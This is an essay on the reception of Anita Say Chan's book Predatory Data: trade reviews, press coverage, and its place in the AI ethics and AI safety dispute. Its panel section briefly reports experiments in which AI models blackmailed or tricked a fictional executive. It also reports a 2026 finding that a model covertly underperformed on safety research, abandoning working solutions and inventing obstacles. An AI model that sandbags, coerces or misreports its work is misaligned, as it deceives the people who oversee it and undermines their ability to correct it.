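# Reception and Criticism of Anita Say Chan's Predatory Data

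## What the book argues

*Predatory Data: Eugenics in Big Tech and Our Fight for an Independent Future* (2025), by Anita Say Chan, is a work of history and social criticism. It connects the eugenics movement of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries with how technology companies and governments now gather data about people and predict their behavior. The University of California Press published it in paperback and as a free ebook on 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Donald Trump's second inauguration. The politics of technology billionaires were already in the news, and journalists quickly covered the book. One press piece, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, used Chan's term "techno-eugenicist" to describe Elon Musk.

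Chan is a scholar at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Her field, science and technology studies, examines how science, technology and society shape one another. She founded the university's Community Data Clinic, and her earlier book *Networking Peripheries* is about technology movements among craft communities in Peru.

### Chan's terms

Eugenics was a movement to improve a population's heredity by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so or excluding them. The English statistician Francis Galton named it in 1883. In a 2025 commentary for *The Public Eye*, Political Research Associates' quarterly about the American right, Chan traces the idea to an argument Galton made in 1865. Galton held that character was hereditary and that welfare kept alive people he considered inferior, and he wanted elites to monitor the population, collect data on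 it and then engineer it. On this account, record-keeping was part of eugenics from the start, which is why Chan's book about data begins with eugenics.

Predatory data is Chan's own term. *Chan Authors New Book Linking Eugenics, Big Tech*, a release from NCSA, the supercomputing centre at Illinois, gives her definition: "the habitual use of data and research methods that exploits the vulnerable" and that "abuses power" through datafication and prediction. Datafication means turning people's lives and conduct into records that someone can count, compare and use for prediction. "Habitual" limits the term to routine methods, so it doesn't cover a leak or a rogue employee. "Research methods" brings in universities as well as companies.

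Chan uses "techno-eugenics" to mean eugenic ideas about superior and inferior people at work in the technology industry. In *An Excerpt from Predatory Data*, taken from the book's conclusion, she describes "a powerful new generation of techno-eugenic promoters" whose gloomy talk of decline now runs alongside the industry's older, more cheerful hype. She thinks both serve to keep dominant groups in power.

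Chan contrasts all this with data pluralism, her term for many community-based ways of gathering and using data in place of one dominant way. It starts from what she calls "the irreducibly varied data methods, formats, tempos, and histories" that people maintain in different places.

### Immigration, the planned city and the measured mind

The first three chapters follow the eugenic side of the history. Chan titles the first "Immigrant Excisions, 'Race Suicide,' and the Eugenic Information Market". Eugenicists used "race suicide" to mean the danger that supposedly superior groups would die out while others multiplied. "Excisions", like "civic amputations" in the introduction, is a surgical metaphor for cutting people out of the body of citizens.

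Her commentary for Political Research Associates summarizes this part of the argument, beginning with the Page Act of 1875, which barred women from "any Oriental country" who were presumed to be coming for "immoral labor". To enter the United States, Chinese women had to supply photographs and written papers showing that they were not prostitutes. Chan calls this the world's first biometric, photographic system for tracking immigrants between continents. The act is eight years older than the word "eugenics", so she is applying the word to earlier arguments about inborn racial character. Publishers Weekly's review of *Predatory Data* singles out a local case from the book, the surveillance of Chinese residents in the Californian mining town of Downieville.

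From such cases Chan draws a general mechanism. Campaigners declare a group a threat, which justifies monitoring it. Officials then treat the resulting files as evidence of the threat, even where the original profile had no basis. In San Francisco, for example, campaigners blamed Chinese women for an impossible 90 per cent of venereal disease. Once officials are used to an instrument, they turn it on other people. Chan's examples include the intelligence tests that the psychologist Henry Goddard tried on immigrants at Ellis Island, the immigration acts of 1917 and 1924, and compulsory sterilisation. Fifteen states passed sterilisation laws between 1907 and 1917, and under California's law institutions sterilised some twenty thousand people between 1909 and 1979.

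The "information market" in the chapter title refers to the money made from eugenics and fear of immigrants. Chan writes that hundreds of American universities taught eugenics by the turn of the century, and that publishers profited from books warning of an alien invasion. Fear created demand for information about immigrants, which in turn increased the fear.

Chapter 2, "Streamlining's Laboratories: Monitoring Culture and Eugenic Design in the Future City", moves from the border to the planned city. Streamlining means removing whatever slows something down, and it becomes sinister when planners apply it to a population, because some residents then count as obstacles. Data & Society's *Resisting Predatory Data* (2025), the record of an online discussion with Chan, similarly says that the anti-immigration and eugenics movements used data about marginalised people to stir up racial division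 "under the guise of streamlining society toward the future". Chan is therefore criticising the language of efficiency as well as the data.

Chapter 3, "Of Merit, Metrics, and Myth", turns from people at the bottom of the eugenic scale to those at the top. Eugenicists used the same tests to label some people "feebleminded" and others gifted. Galton hoped that selective breeding would produce "a galaxy of genius". Chan's subtitle for the chapter pairs "cognitive elites", people who claim authority based on superior intelligence, with techno-eugenics in the knowledge economy. Here her history reaches Silicon Valley and figures such as Musk and the investor Peter Thiel.

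### Two ways to map a population

Chapter 4, "Relational Infrastructures: Feminist Refusals and Immigrant Data Solidarities", turns to people who were counting and mapping in the same decades for different purposes. Two sets of coloured maps illustrate the difference.

Madison Grant, a New York lawyer and eugenicist, published *The Passing of the Great Race* in 1916. The book contained maps of Europe that divided its inhabitants into Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean races and traced their movements over several thousand years. The colours mark the zones where one race predominated according to Grant's theory; he conducted no survey. He used the maps to support his claim that Nordic people had made the United States and that immigrants of other stock were swamping them. Chan stresses the book's reach, with eight editions and several translations. Advocates of immigration limits used it in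 the years before the 1924 act. *Power of Racial Mapping*, Lavery's study of the Yale geographer and eugenicist Ellsworth Huntington, shows that Huntington's racial maps contributed to the same campaign for restriction.

The *Hull-House Maps and Papers* of 1895 came from a Chicago settlement house, where reformers lived among poor immigrants and ran services for them. Census figures in Lohr's *Data and Display Decisions for the Hull-House Maps* show that Chicago grew from about 500,000 people in 1880 to nearly 1.1 million in 1890, when almost four in five were immigrants or the children of immigrants. Florence Kelley, who lived at Hull House, directed the local part of a federal investigation into city slums, and the fieldwork ran from April to July 1893, according to the Newberry Library's *Nationalities of Chicago by City Block, 1895*. From the answers to more than sixty questions, the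 Hull House residents chose to map two, nationality and wages.

Lohr's *Hull-House Maps & Papers, 125 Years Later* describes the resulting set of eight maps, which covered the district just east of Hull-House and showed where people came from and what they earned in a week. Readers could see poverty street by street, and the accompanying essays covered problems such as sweatshops and child labour, which Kelley wanted the law to control. Mapping the Nation's *Maps of Gilded Age San Francisco, Chicago, and New York* notes that Agnes Holbrook, who designed the maps with Kelley, also explained how they were made and printed the questionnaires. Readers could therefore check which questions the map colours were based on.

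The Hull House residents sorted their neighbours by nationality, much as a restrictionist might have done, and worked from figures that Congress had ordered, so the contrast is not simply between bad official data and good community data. But Kelley and Holbrook lived in the district they mapped, showed low pay alongside origin, and wanted better conditions for the people on the map, whereas Grant wanted fewer such people in the country. In *Mapping Society*, a history of social cartography, Vaughan similarly calls the Chicago work "more benign" than the mapping of Chinatown in California.

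In the Data & Society discussion, Chan called Hull House "a pluralistic space for data solidarity". Immigrants met there with feminist researchers whom the universities would not accept, and together they opposed Social Darwinism, the doctrine that social rank reflects natural fitness. She concludes that eugenic data practices prevailed by choice, since other people in the same period used different methods, and that today's technology is also a choice.

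### Community data and the playbook

According to New Books Network's *Anita Say Chan, "Predatory Data"*, the page for a podcast interview, Chan gives half of the book to small community-led projects, past and present. Chapter 5, "The Coalitional Lives of Data Pluralism", follows feminist resistance across generations and into Latin America, the region she studied in earlier research. KSQD's *Predatory Data*, a Californian radio interview with Chan, covered Brazil's open-source software movement, in which programmers share code that anyone may use and change, among other topics.

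Chapter 6 applies the argument to community data projects, including some in Champaign, Illinois, where Chan works. Its subtitle uses the word "pluri-temporalities" for a fairly simple idea. Technology companies work to one urgent timetable, which Chan calls "innovation time". A project that depends on trust between a university and its neighbours has to move more slowly, at a pace the people involved can keep, and Chan sees this slowness as a strength.

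The conclusion is a playbook of tactics for readers who want to resist. Tactic 5, "Defending Improbable Worlds", contains the book's most general objection to AI. A predictive system gives the user the likeliest answer based on a set of data, so it tends to return whatever is most common in the data. Chan argues that it therefore favours the outlook of the majority. Improbable worlds are the communities and outcomes that exist despite being unlikely. Her first example is the planet Earth, in a universe mostly hostile to life.

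Chan makes two criticisms of prediction. The first is that it is sometimes wrong in a systematic way. COMPAS, software that judges in several American states have used, overestimated the likelihood that Black people would commit future crimes and underestimated it for white people. At Chan's own university, Proctorio, a program that watches students during online exams, too often flagged students of colour and students with visual impairments as cheats. Her second criticism would apply even if every forecast were accurate. Music platforms measure what listeners already like, and musicians who write to suit those measurements produce more of the same, so other kinds of music never get made. Better data might fix COMPAS but wouldn't help the musicians, because the most probable taste would still determine what everyone is expected to make.

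Chan calls for data "from below", which people gather in a particular place while remaining accountable to those they describe. She does not ask anyone to give up data, but she rejects the "god's eye view from nowhere", a phrase she borrows from the theorist Donna Haraway.

### Resemblance, influence or descent

The continuity claim, that eugenics and present data practices are connected, can be made at three strengths. The weakest version is that the two work alike, since both use data to rank people and present the ranking as objective. Comparing the methods is enough to support this version, which could be true even if today's software engineers knew nothing of eugenics. A stronger version is that the people who build or commission today's systems have taken ideas from eugenics, knowingly or at second hand. To support it, a historian would have to find the borrowing in what those people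 read, studied or cited. The strongest version is direct descent, which requires an unbroken chain of institutions, instruments or laws from the eugenicists' files to a modern database.

Chan variously claims resemblance, influence and descent, sometimes within a page. In her commentary for Political Research Associates, she claims resemblance when she compares the Page Act with CBP Home, an app through which the American border agency invites migrants to register and leave, and writes that the old system worked "much like" the new one. She claims influence when she writes that the Trump administration's strategy "builds from this 19th-century movement's playbook", and descent when she writes that the data economy beneath the American immigration system "began with these ideas and techniques".

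The book's conclusion is less clear about whether techno-eugenic ideas persisted without a break. Chan describes technology there as making a "return to the majoritarian, probable world terms of techno-eugenicists", which could describe ideas that lapsed and came back. But her phrase about a "new generation" of promoters suggests that somebody taught them.

The publisher uses firmer words. In its abstract, it calls Chan's book the first "to draw a direct line" from the "datafication and prediction techniques of past eugenicists" to the "big data" regimes of today. Most readers will take "a direct line" to mean descent, though it can also mean only that two things are alike. The page for the free edition says instead that the book "illuminates the connections." The abstract also makes a broader claim than Chan's commentary does. Her plainest statement of descent is about immigration control,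 where she can point to particular laws and border procedures, while the publisher's claim covers big data as a whole.

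## First reviews and press coverage, November 2024 to spring 2025

The earliest notices of Chan's book were for people deciding what to buy. The American book trade magazine Publishers Weekly reviewed it on 7 November 2024, two months before publication. Library reviewers also covered it, two news outlets ran pieces in the first two days of January 2025, and radio and podcast hosts interviewed Chan that spring. Most notices were short and friendly, and several share whole sentences with publicity from the publisher and the university.

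### Trade and library reviews

Publishers Weekly's reviewer called the book an "illuminating and unsettling depiction" of technology companies "deeply enmeshed in an ethically compromised brand of social science". The review's other five sentences summarize the book, beginning with the strongest version of the continuity claim. According to the reviewer, Chan argues that the data economy is "a direct product of the eugenics movement", whereas the industry presents it as the inevitable result of progress.

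The reviewer first cites Chan's account of Downieville, where eugenicists in charge of public policy had Chinese residents watched from 1890 to 1930 because they thought the community was "defined by hereditary vices". The review then turns to Harvard, Northwestern and Berkeley, which helped make eugenics an authoritative field that could justify immigration bans and forced sterilisation. Chan connects this academic work to smart cities, where managers use sensors and data to run services, and to eugenicists' plans for "purified" elite lives without "anomalies". In the review's last example, eugenicists took intelligence test scores as proof that low intelligence was inherited and concluded that public education was a useless expense. Chan finds similar rhetoric against education in Peter Thiel and Elon Musk.

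Downieville and the universities belong to the history of eugenics itself. Only the smart cities and the billionaires connect that history to the present, and the reviewer describes those connections in weaker terms. The reviewer writes that old policies "inspire" the smart city and that what Thiel and Musk say about education is "similar" to what eugenicists said. Neither influence nor resemblance would make the data economy a direct product of eugenics, which the reviewer didn't acknowledge. The review also omits the community projects that fill the second half of the book, so a bookseller who read nothing else would have taken *Predatory Data* for an exposé.

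Choice, a magazine that American academic librarians use to select books, made a more modest comparison. In an extract printed by the bookseller Schweitzer, its reviewer writes that eugenicists defended their beliefs as "evidence-based", and that technology companies now harm minority groups "under the guise of technological impartiality". The reviewer joins the two claims with "just as", which asserts only a resemblance. Unlike Publishers Weekly, Choice mentioned the book's closing playbook and its advice on resisting systems "that recreate our biased past". Choice's reviewers normally also grade a book and name the readers it suits, but the extract includes neither, and publishers choose extracts that help to sell a book.

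Midwest Book Review, which recommends many titles to libraries, looks mainly at how useful the book would be to them. In the passage that the bookseller Better Read quotes, its reviewer counts twenty-four pages of references, ten of notes and four of index, about a seventh of the volume. The reviewer calls the book "an impressive and original work of exhaustive research" and recommends it for media studies collections and as supplementary reading for courses on feminist theory and the computer industry. The page count shows only how much Chan cited, and the reviewer does not discuss whether the sources support the argument.

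### How independent the praise was

Booksellers print a second extract from Midwest Book Review, and very little of it is the reviewer's own. The publisher's description begins by saying that *Predatory Data* "illuminates the throughline" between the nineteenth-century movements and present-day surveillance. In Schweitzer's extract, the reviewer replaces the title with Chan's name and repeats the next twenty words exactly. The reviewer also repeats the description's last sentence, replacing "this book" with the title and adding one adverb, so that the book now "effectively charts a path" to a new historical consciousness. The only other addition is the word "Invaluable". The publisher almost certainly wrote these sentences first, since they also appear word for word in a radio station's notice and a podcast's episode summary.

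The line that booksellers quote from Eurasia Review, an online news and analysis site, comes from a University of Illinois announcement, *New book connects eugenics to Big Tech* (2025), which a press-release service carried on 9 January 2025. The sentence in the announcement begins "Her book shares lessons that society can learn" and mentions today's data initiatives and the earlier feminists and immigrants who refused eugenic models. Eurasia Review's version has "Chan's" instead of "Her", but the other twenty-nine words are the same. Booksellers therefore list under reviews a sentence that Chan's employer wrote to announce the book, and that sentence contains no judgement of it.

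The same announcement appeared on other sites. The university's School of Information Sciences published a version, *Chan authors new book connecting eugenics and Big Tech* (2025), which adds that the San Francisco Chronicle and Mother Jones had featured the book. NCSA reprinted that version. Such reprinting is ordinary in book publicity, but it makes the number of favourable notices a poor guide to how many people had read the book and formed a view of it. Publishers Weekly and Choice, however, wrote their own accounts.

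The University of California Press also prints endorsements from four scholars. Endorsements are weaker evidence than reviews, because publishers request them before a book comes out and have no reason to print unfavourable ones, but they do show how sympathetic specialists understood the argument. Nick Couldry, coauthor of *The Costs of Connection*, made the largest historical claim, that Chan takes eugenics as "the founding moment of modernity's drive to data extraction". Mary L. Gray, coauthor of *Ghost Work*, a book about the hidden human labour behind automated services, wrote first of "striking parallels" and two sentences later of the "persistent continuity of predatory data methods across generations". Gray thus moved from saying that past and present practices are alike towards saying that one descends from the other, much as Chan sometimes does.

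The other two endorsers focused more on what readers might do. Shaka McGlotten, who writes on media and queer social life, praised the book's attention to community-based alternatives rooted in feminist and Indigenous perspectives and those of people of colour. Nishant Shah, who directs the Digital Narratives Studio at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, called the book "the framework that we have been waiting for" in efforts to decolonise data practices. Gray also mentioned the community leaders and partners whose examples Chan uses. Together, the endorsements gave more information about the constructive half of the book than the Publishers Weekly review did.

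### Musk and Thiel move to the front

The Publishers Weekly review mentions Musk and Thiel in the fifth of its six sentences, as examples of hostility to public education. Trump then chose Musk to help lead a drive to cut the federal government. Eight weeks after the review, Mother Jones, a left-leaning American magazine, began its piece on the book by discussing Musk.

The Chronicle's headline was more cautious than Mother Jones's. The School of Information Sciences' *In the Media*, a running list of press mentions, gives the Chronicle's headline of 1 January 2025 as "Author Anita Say Chan Thinks Silicon Valley May Have a Eugenics Problem", followed by a promise to explain why. The Chronicle's editors attributed the idea to Chan and qualified it with "may". The next day, Mother Jones presented the idea as fact in its headline, "Eugenics Isn't Dead—It's Thriving in Tech".

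The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group that follows the politics of genetic technology, reposted the opening of the Mother Jones piece. The excerpt begins with Musk's calls for an "efficient" government and his wish to end working from home, which many disabled people need as an accommodation. The magazine finds these less surprising "when you view him as a techno-eugenicist". It then describes early eugenicists, who supported forced hysterectomies and tried to keep "inferior" immigrants out, presents Musk and Thiel as their successors, and accuses both men of promoting "fraudulent race science". The excerpt gives examples only for Musk. He had amplified users of X, his social network, who argued that people of European descent are biologically superior. When a user suggested that students at historically Black institutions have lower IQs, he replied that it would take a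 deadly plane crash to change what he saw as a crazy diversity policy.

This emphasis in Mother Jones has a basis in Chan's book, whose third chapter leads to Musk and Thiel. The complaint about efficiency also fits her criticism of streamlining in the second. But the Mother Jones opening is about what powerful men believe and leaves out data collection, the subject of the book's title. A post on X can show that its author holds a belief about race and intelligence, or is willing to spread one, but not that a company's databases owe anything to eugenic record-keeping. Chan's objections to COMPAS and exam-monitoring software concern how those systems treat people, so they would be unaffected if every technology billionaire rejected race science.

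The university's publicity did not name either man, but it also became more political. In January 2025 the School of Information Sciences described companies that target minorities for profit. Fourteen months later the Association of American Publishers made the book a finalist in the computing and information sciences category of its PROSE Awards for professional and scholarly publishing. In its announcement, *Chan's "Predatory Data" named a 2026 PROSE Award finalist* (2026), the school extended its account of predatory data to practices that strengthen majoritarian politics and "normalize authoritarian appetites". Nature had recommended the book for summer reading in July 2025, according to the school's list of press mentions.

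### Radio, podcasts and the community projects

Broadcasters mostly kept to the history of data. KPFA, a listener-funded station in Berkeley, interviewed Chan on its programme *Against the Grain*. Its notice, *The Misuse of Data from Eugenics to Big Tech*, presents Chan's argument that eugenicists had already amassed and analysed data "in order to justify social hierarchies", although large-scale collection of personal data is commonly assumed to be unique to our era. The notice also mentions "alternative traditions of data in the cause of social justice", but not Musk or Thiel.

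KSQD, a radio station in Santa Cruz, paid more attention to the alternatives. Meilin Obinata, a guest host, and Reggie Meisler, a local activist, talked with Chan about the role of universities today, open-source software in Brazil and the data that Chicago activists gathered more than a century ago. The last two topics come from the constructive half of the book. The rest of KSQD's notice is the publisher's description. The station also directed listeners to its earlier interview with Malcolm Harris, author of *Palo Alto*, for more on eugenics in the development of Silicon Valley. Local history of that kind might provide evidence of influence or descent, since it deals with particular people and institutions and what they passed on.

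New Books Network, a group of podcasts in which academics interview authors, released two conversations with Chan. Michael LaMagna, a professor of library services at Delaware County Community College in Pennsylvania, hosted the first, which came out on 25 March 2025 and runs for an hour and seventeen minutes. Its published summary is again the publisher's description. The second came out on 15 April and runs for forty-six minutes. Laura Stark, who teaches at Vanderbilt University, prepared it with about a dozen students from a course called "The Politics of AI". Data & Society held its panel on eugenics in the technology industry on 10 April.

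Stark and the students wrote their own summary, which contains the clearest argument in any of the broadcast notices. According to the New Books Network page, Chan disagrees with the "common refrain" that AI is neither good nor bad because everything depends on its use. The reason given is that developers train AI on big data, which rests on long-standing practices, policies and ways of thinking that harm people who do not conform, especially immigrants, feminists and people on low incomes. If so, part of the harm is already in the data before anyone decides how to use the finished system.

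Hull House complicates this reply, since its residents used official data in a way Chan admires. That seems to support the common refrain. Chan could answer that a Hull House resident ran the local data collection, so it differed from the eugenicists' kind. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on who gathers the data and for what purpose, and it leaves open the possibility that the same people could build an AI system on acceptable terms. Chan's proposal for data "from below" seems to allow for that too.

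In summarizing the book, Stark also covers the community projects, naming Hull House and Champaign, and finds both "fuel for political outrage" and "fodder for solidarity and hope". Porchlight, the bookseller that published an excerpt from the conclusion, introduced Chan through the "rich history of people rising up". Broadcasters and some booksellers therefore gave the constructive half of the book a fair share of attention, but Publishers Weekly left it out, as did Mother Jones in its opening.

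None of the broadcasters' notices mentions a disagreement with Chan, but notices are meant to attract listeners and rarely report the awkward moments of an interview. They also don't describe what the community projects achieved. KSQD lists Brazilian open-source software as a topic without saying whether it changed who controls data in Brazil, and Stark's summary praises the Champaign initiatives without describing a result. Anyone persuaded by Chan's criticism of prediction would want to know whether slow, local projects can do the jobs that governments and companies now use large databases for, such as deciding who gets a benefit or where to send an ambulance.

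## The book in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, from April 2025

In April 2025 Chan brought her book into a dispute, already several years old, over which of AI's dangers deserve attention first. The two sides are usually called AI ethics and AI safety, but these names don't distinguish them well, since each side thinks its own subject is a matter of both ethics and safety.

People in AI ethics put discrimination, surveillance, labour and corporate power first. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, one of the best known among them, co-led Google's ethical AI research team until 2020. Data & Society writes that Google fired her for raising concerns about discrimination in the workplace, while Google maintained that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Chan's cases, such as COMPAS and the exam-monitoring software, are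 typical of these concerns, because in each an institution had already used a system on people who had little say in it.

People in AI safety worry most about losing control of very capable AI and the catastrophe that could follow. Ozy Brennan explains the fear in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Engineers can switch off and repair an ordinary program that malfunctions, but a "misaligned" AI, whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might drive humanity extinct to stop them from switching it off. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore wants an indefinite pause in AI research.

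The two sides differ most over who does the harm. AI ethics researchers study cases in which a company or government harms people with the help of a machine, while AI safety researchers fear that the machine itself could harm everyone, including the company. A regulator who accepts the first account will try to restrain companies, and one who accepts the second will want proof that anybody can control the machine. A person can hold both worries, but the groups compete for money and public attention, and each suspects the other of helping the industry draw attention away from the more serious harm.

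### The panel of 10 April 2025

Data & Society, a research institute with which Chan is affiliated, hosted a discussion between Chan, Gebru and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies ideas about human extinction. Torres once belonged to the school of thought they now attack. Maia Woluchem of the institute moderated. All three speakers were critics of the technology industry, and nobody represented the AI safety side.

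Torres made the boldest claim of the event, that "We are facing an existential threat from techno-eugenics". They rated it as more probable and a greater risk than an asteroid hitting the earth. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, since asteroids large enough to threaten humanity almost never hit. "Existential" is the AI safety side's own term, and Torres was using it against people in the industry.

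Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* uses the term "digital eugenics" for the view, held by some people in technology, that digital minds should replace biological humans altogether. If they got their way, humanity would end. AI-safety researchers fear much the same outcome but expect it to happen by accident, while Torres is worried about people who would choose it.

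Gebru objected that the public now asks what a superintelligent thing will do, rather than what people are doing when they amass power, exploit the environment and steal data. In Gebru's words, "the conversation shifts to ascribing agency onto an artifact", and on this view, talk of a dangerous machine is convenient for the people building it.

Experiments on misbehaving models are a fair test of this objection. Mother Jones (2026) recounts one that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025. Its researchers presented leading models with an imaginary executive who had made a business decision the models did not like. In more than three-quarters of the simulations across five of the models, the model tried to blackmail or trick the executive. Gebru could reasonably answer that people trained the models and wrote a scenario designed to provoke them.

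In November 2026, OpenAI published a harder case, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as capabilities research, and about 10 per cent when they presented it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

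An account of a model's behavior does not excuse the company that made it, just as a report on failing brakes does not excuse the carmaker. It can give outsiders better questions to ask the company. Gebru's warning is useful for discussions of superintelligence that never mention a company, but less so when a model's behavior is the evidence against the company.

In the remark published from the panel, Chan told the audience that "the tools and methodologies" for different conversations about data already exist, and urged them to leave their comfort zones and build other forms of solidarity. The remark was not about machines or extinction. Data & Society put *Predatory Data* on the panel's reading list alongside the paper in which Gebru and Torres gave their own history of eugenics in technology.

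### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the news site Truthdig, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a conversation between them. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they argued in full that the seven overlapping ideologies behind the acronym explain why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work.

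| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example by living indefinitely or becoming far more intelligent |
| Extropianism | Humanity should settle space and become, or create, new kinds of mind |
| Singularitarianism | Humans will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| Cosmism | Much the same as extropianism, with its hopes set on the wider cosmos |
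| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better; Yudkowsky founded the community |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | The effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

The claimed descent from eugenics runs through transhumanism. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In the first, Galton's followers tried to control who had children. In the second, which began in the later twentieth century, enthusiasts hoped to use new technology to improve people directly. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two. He promoted the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years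 later. Globaia, in an outline of the paper, dates the transhumanist movement to the late 1980s, about thirty years after Huxley's essay. A historian would therefore need to show that Huxley influenced the later movement beyond giving it a name.

The personal connections are much easier to follow after the 1980s. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, traces them through the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom joined the Extropians' email list as a graduate student, then co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and began reworking transhumanist ideas for academic philosophers. He coined "existential risk" in 2002 and mentored Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who popularized longtermism. Crary complains that Ord and MacAskill present longtermism as a break from standard effective altruism without mentioning that the views behind it had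 circulated in Silicon Valley decades earlier.

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk also lists "dysgenic" pressures among its dangers, a plainly eugenic worry that less intellectually gifted people might have more children and so lower the population's abilities. Bostrom thought the process was too slow to matter before other technologies overtook it. Even so, this is better evidence of inheritance from eugenics than a shared mailing list, because Galton would have recognised the idea.

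Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents the paper on a page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which concludes that "the normative framework that motivates much of this goal [building AGI]" has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that eugenicists' contempt for supposedly inferior people persists among those building AGI, and that companies talk about safety and benefit to humanity to escape responsibility for present harms.

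Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against a defined purpose. A machine meant to do everything has no such purpose, so nobody can say what passing a test would mean. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for particular tasks. Anthropic's experiment suggests a partial answer, since its researchers could test general-purpose models for one kind of misconduct. But they could not use such a test to show that a model is safe in every other situation, which is the harder demand Gebru and Torres make.

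The historical case is weakest at its last step, from a philosophy to a company's decision to build AGI. Founders and early funders may well have believed in a transhuman future. But Anthropic was worth $380 billion by the spring of 2026, according to Mother Jones, and investors could want a share of that without holding any theory about the far future.

### Critics of the acronym

The most obvious objection is that an idea's origins don't refute it. Galton also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to find racial bias in systems like COMPAS. Brennan similarly argues that the dispute with Torres over longtermism is really about facts. Whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years, whatever their philosophy.

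Gebru and Torres can reply that they are explaining why people want AGI, and that motives have histories. If a movement has inherited the belief that intelligence is the measure of a person's worth, knowing where that belief came from helps critics see where to look for prejudice. This seems to me a good reason to investigate, but critics would still need evidence of what people in the movement believe today. The reply also doesn't address whether people can control AGI, because a machine could escape its makers' control whatever they believed.

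Brennan's main complaint is that the acronym groups together people who oppose one another. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen believes that anyone who delays AI is responsible for deaths, because AI could have helped the sick and the starving. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, answers that AI's boosters and its "doomers" have common origins, and that nobody can understand their quarrel without knowing those origins. Brennan largely grants this, since Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique and that minds descended from ours can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

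The comparison supports Torres on intellectual history and Brennan on politics. A peasant who understood liberal democracy still couldn't tell from that alone which party wanted to cut taxes, and a reader who understands TESCREAL can't tell from the label whether someone wants to build AGI or ban it. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so Torres and Yudkowsky want something similar for different reasons.

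Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, answers the same complaint with more suspicion, calling effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". On this account, the movement's leaders and funders turned the older optimism about technology into a concern with safety while continuing to promote the same aims. That would explain why opponents of reckless AI development sound so unlike Andreessen, but a claim about hidden intentions needs more evidence than a resemblance between two sets of ideas. Brennan points out that large effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy also pay for work that mainly helps people alive now, which counts against the idea that aid is only a disguise.

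Many people who fear losing control of AI hold none of these ideologies. Brennan says it is not uncommon for effective altruists to accept the arguments about AI while rejecting transhumanism and extropianism. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, came to the subject through decades of research on neural networks. The reply in Globaia's outline is that not everyone associated with an ideology believes all of it, that many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection, and that the paper is about what drives the race to build AGI. That limit is sensible, but it means Gebru and Torres cannot use the bundle's history to dismiss a particular researcher's warning.

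### Chan's different route to Thiel and Musk

Chan's history leads to some of the same billionaires as Gebru and Torres's, but they trace philosophers and their circles, while she traces the tools that officials used on people, from immigration files to intelligence tests. *Digital Eugenics under the Guise of Neutral Data*, a Russian review of the book by Dmitry Belyaev (2026), gives page references that make this history fairly clear. It begins with Henry Goddard's 1913 tests at Ellis Island, which used questions that foreigners could hardly have understood. Goddard declared about 80 per cent of the immigrants mentally deficient. Eugenicists used such results to present inequality as natural, which also helped their case against public education.

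Two pages later, in Belyaev's account, Chan turns to charities that have adopted venture capital methods and gather detailed data to pick out the "deserving" poor. The comparison shows why Chan draws on the history of testing. In both cases, somebody measures people to decide who is worth spending money on, and the measurement makes the decision look impartial.

Thiel and Musk appear as people who think they have passed the test. Belyaev reports that Chan cites Thiel's doubts about mass higher education and Musk's circulation of "white genocide" memes in 2023. Chan treats these as symptoms of a wider belief that a "cognitive elite" has earned the right to shape everyone's future. Public statements are suitable evidence for this claim about self-image, but weaker evidence about how either man's companies handle data, a gap that had already appeared in the Mother Jones coverage of January 2025.

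Critics who link Thiel to TESCREAL have a different concern from Chan's. Tech Policy Press discusses an interview in which Thiel hesitated when asked whether the human race should endure, and then said of uploading minds to computers, "I'd rather have my body". His answers matter a great deal to people who fear the replacement of humanity, but they have little bearing on Chan's argument, because she objects to the ranking of people who are already alive.

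Longtermism and effective altruism do not appear in Belyaev's chapter-by-chapter summary or in the part of the conclusion that Porchlight published. In that excerpt, Chan condemns "inflated cries of existential crisis" along with "xenophobic paranoia", calling both old strategies for justifying authoritarian rule and securing the dominance of majorities. The first phrase could be read as an attack on AI safety, but this description fits the panic over "race suicide" much better than it fits a worry about machines. Chan's criticism of AI in the same passage is about prediction and does not depend on superintelligence.

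Brennan's objections therefore apply to Gebru and Torres's argument. Chan's case about COMPAS or immigration files doesn't depend on the acronym or on the seven ideologies forming one bundle.

### Breeding cleverer people to control AI

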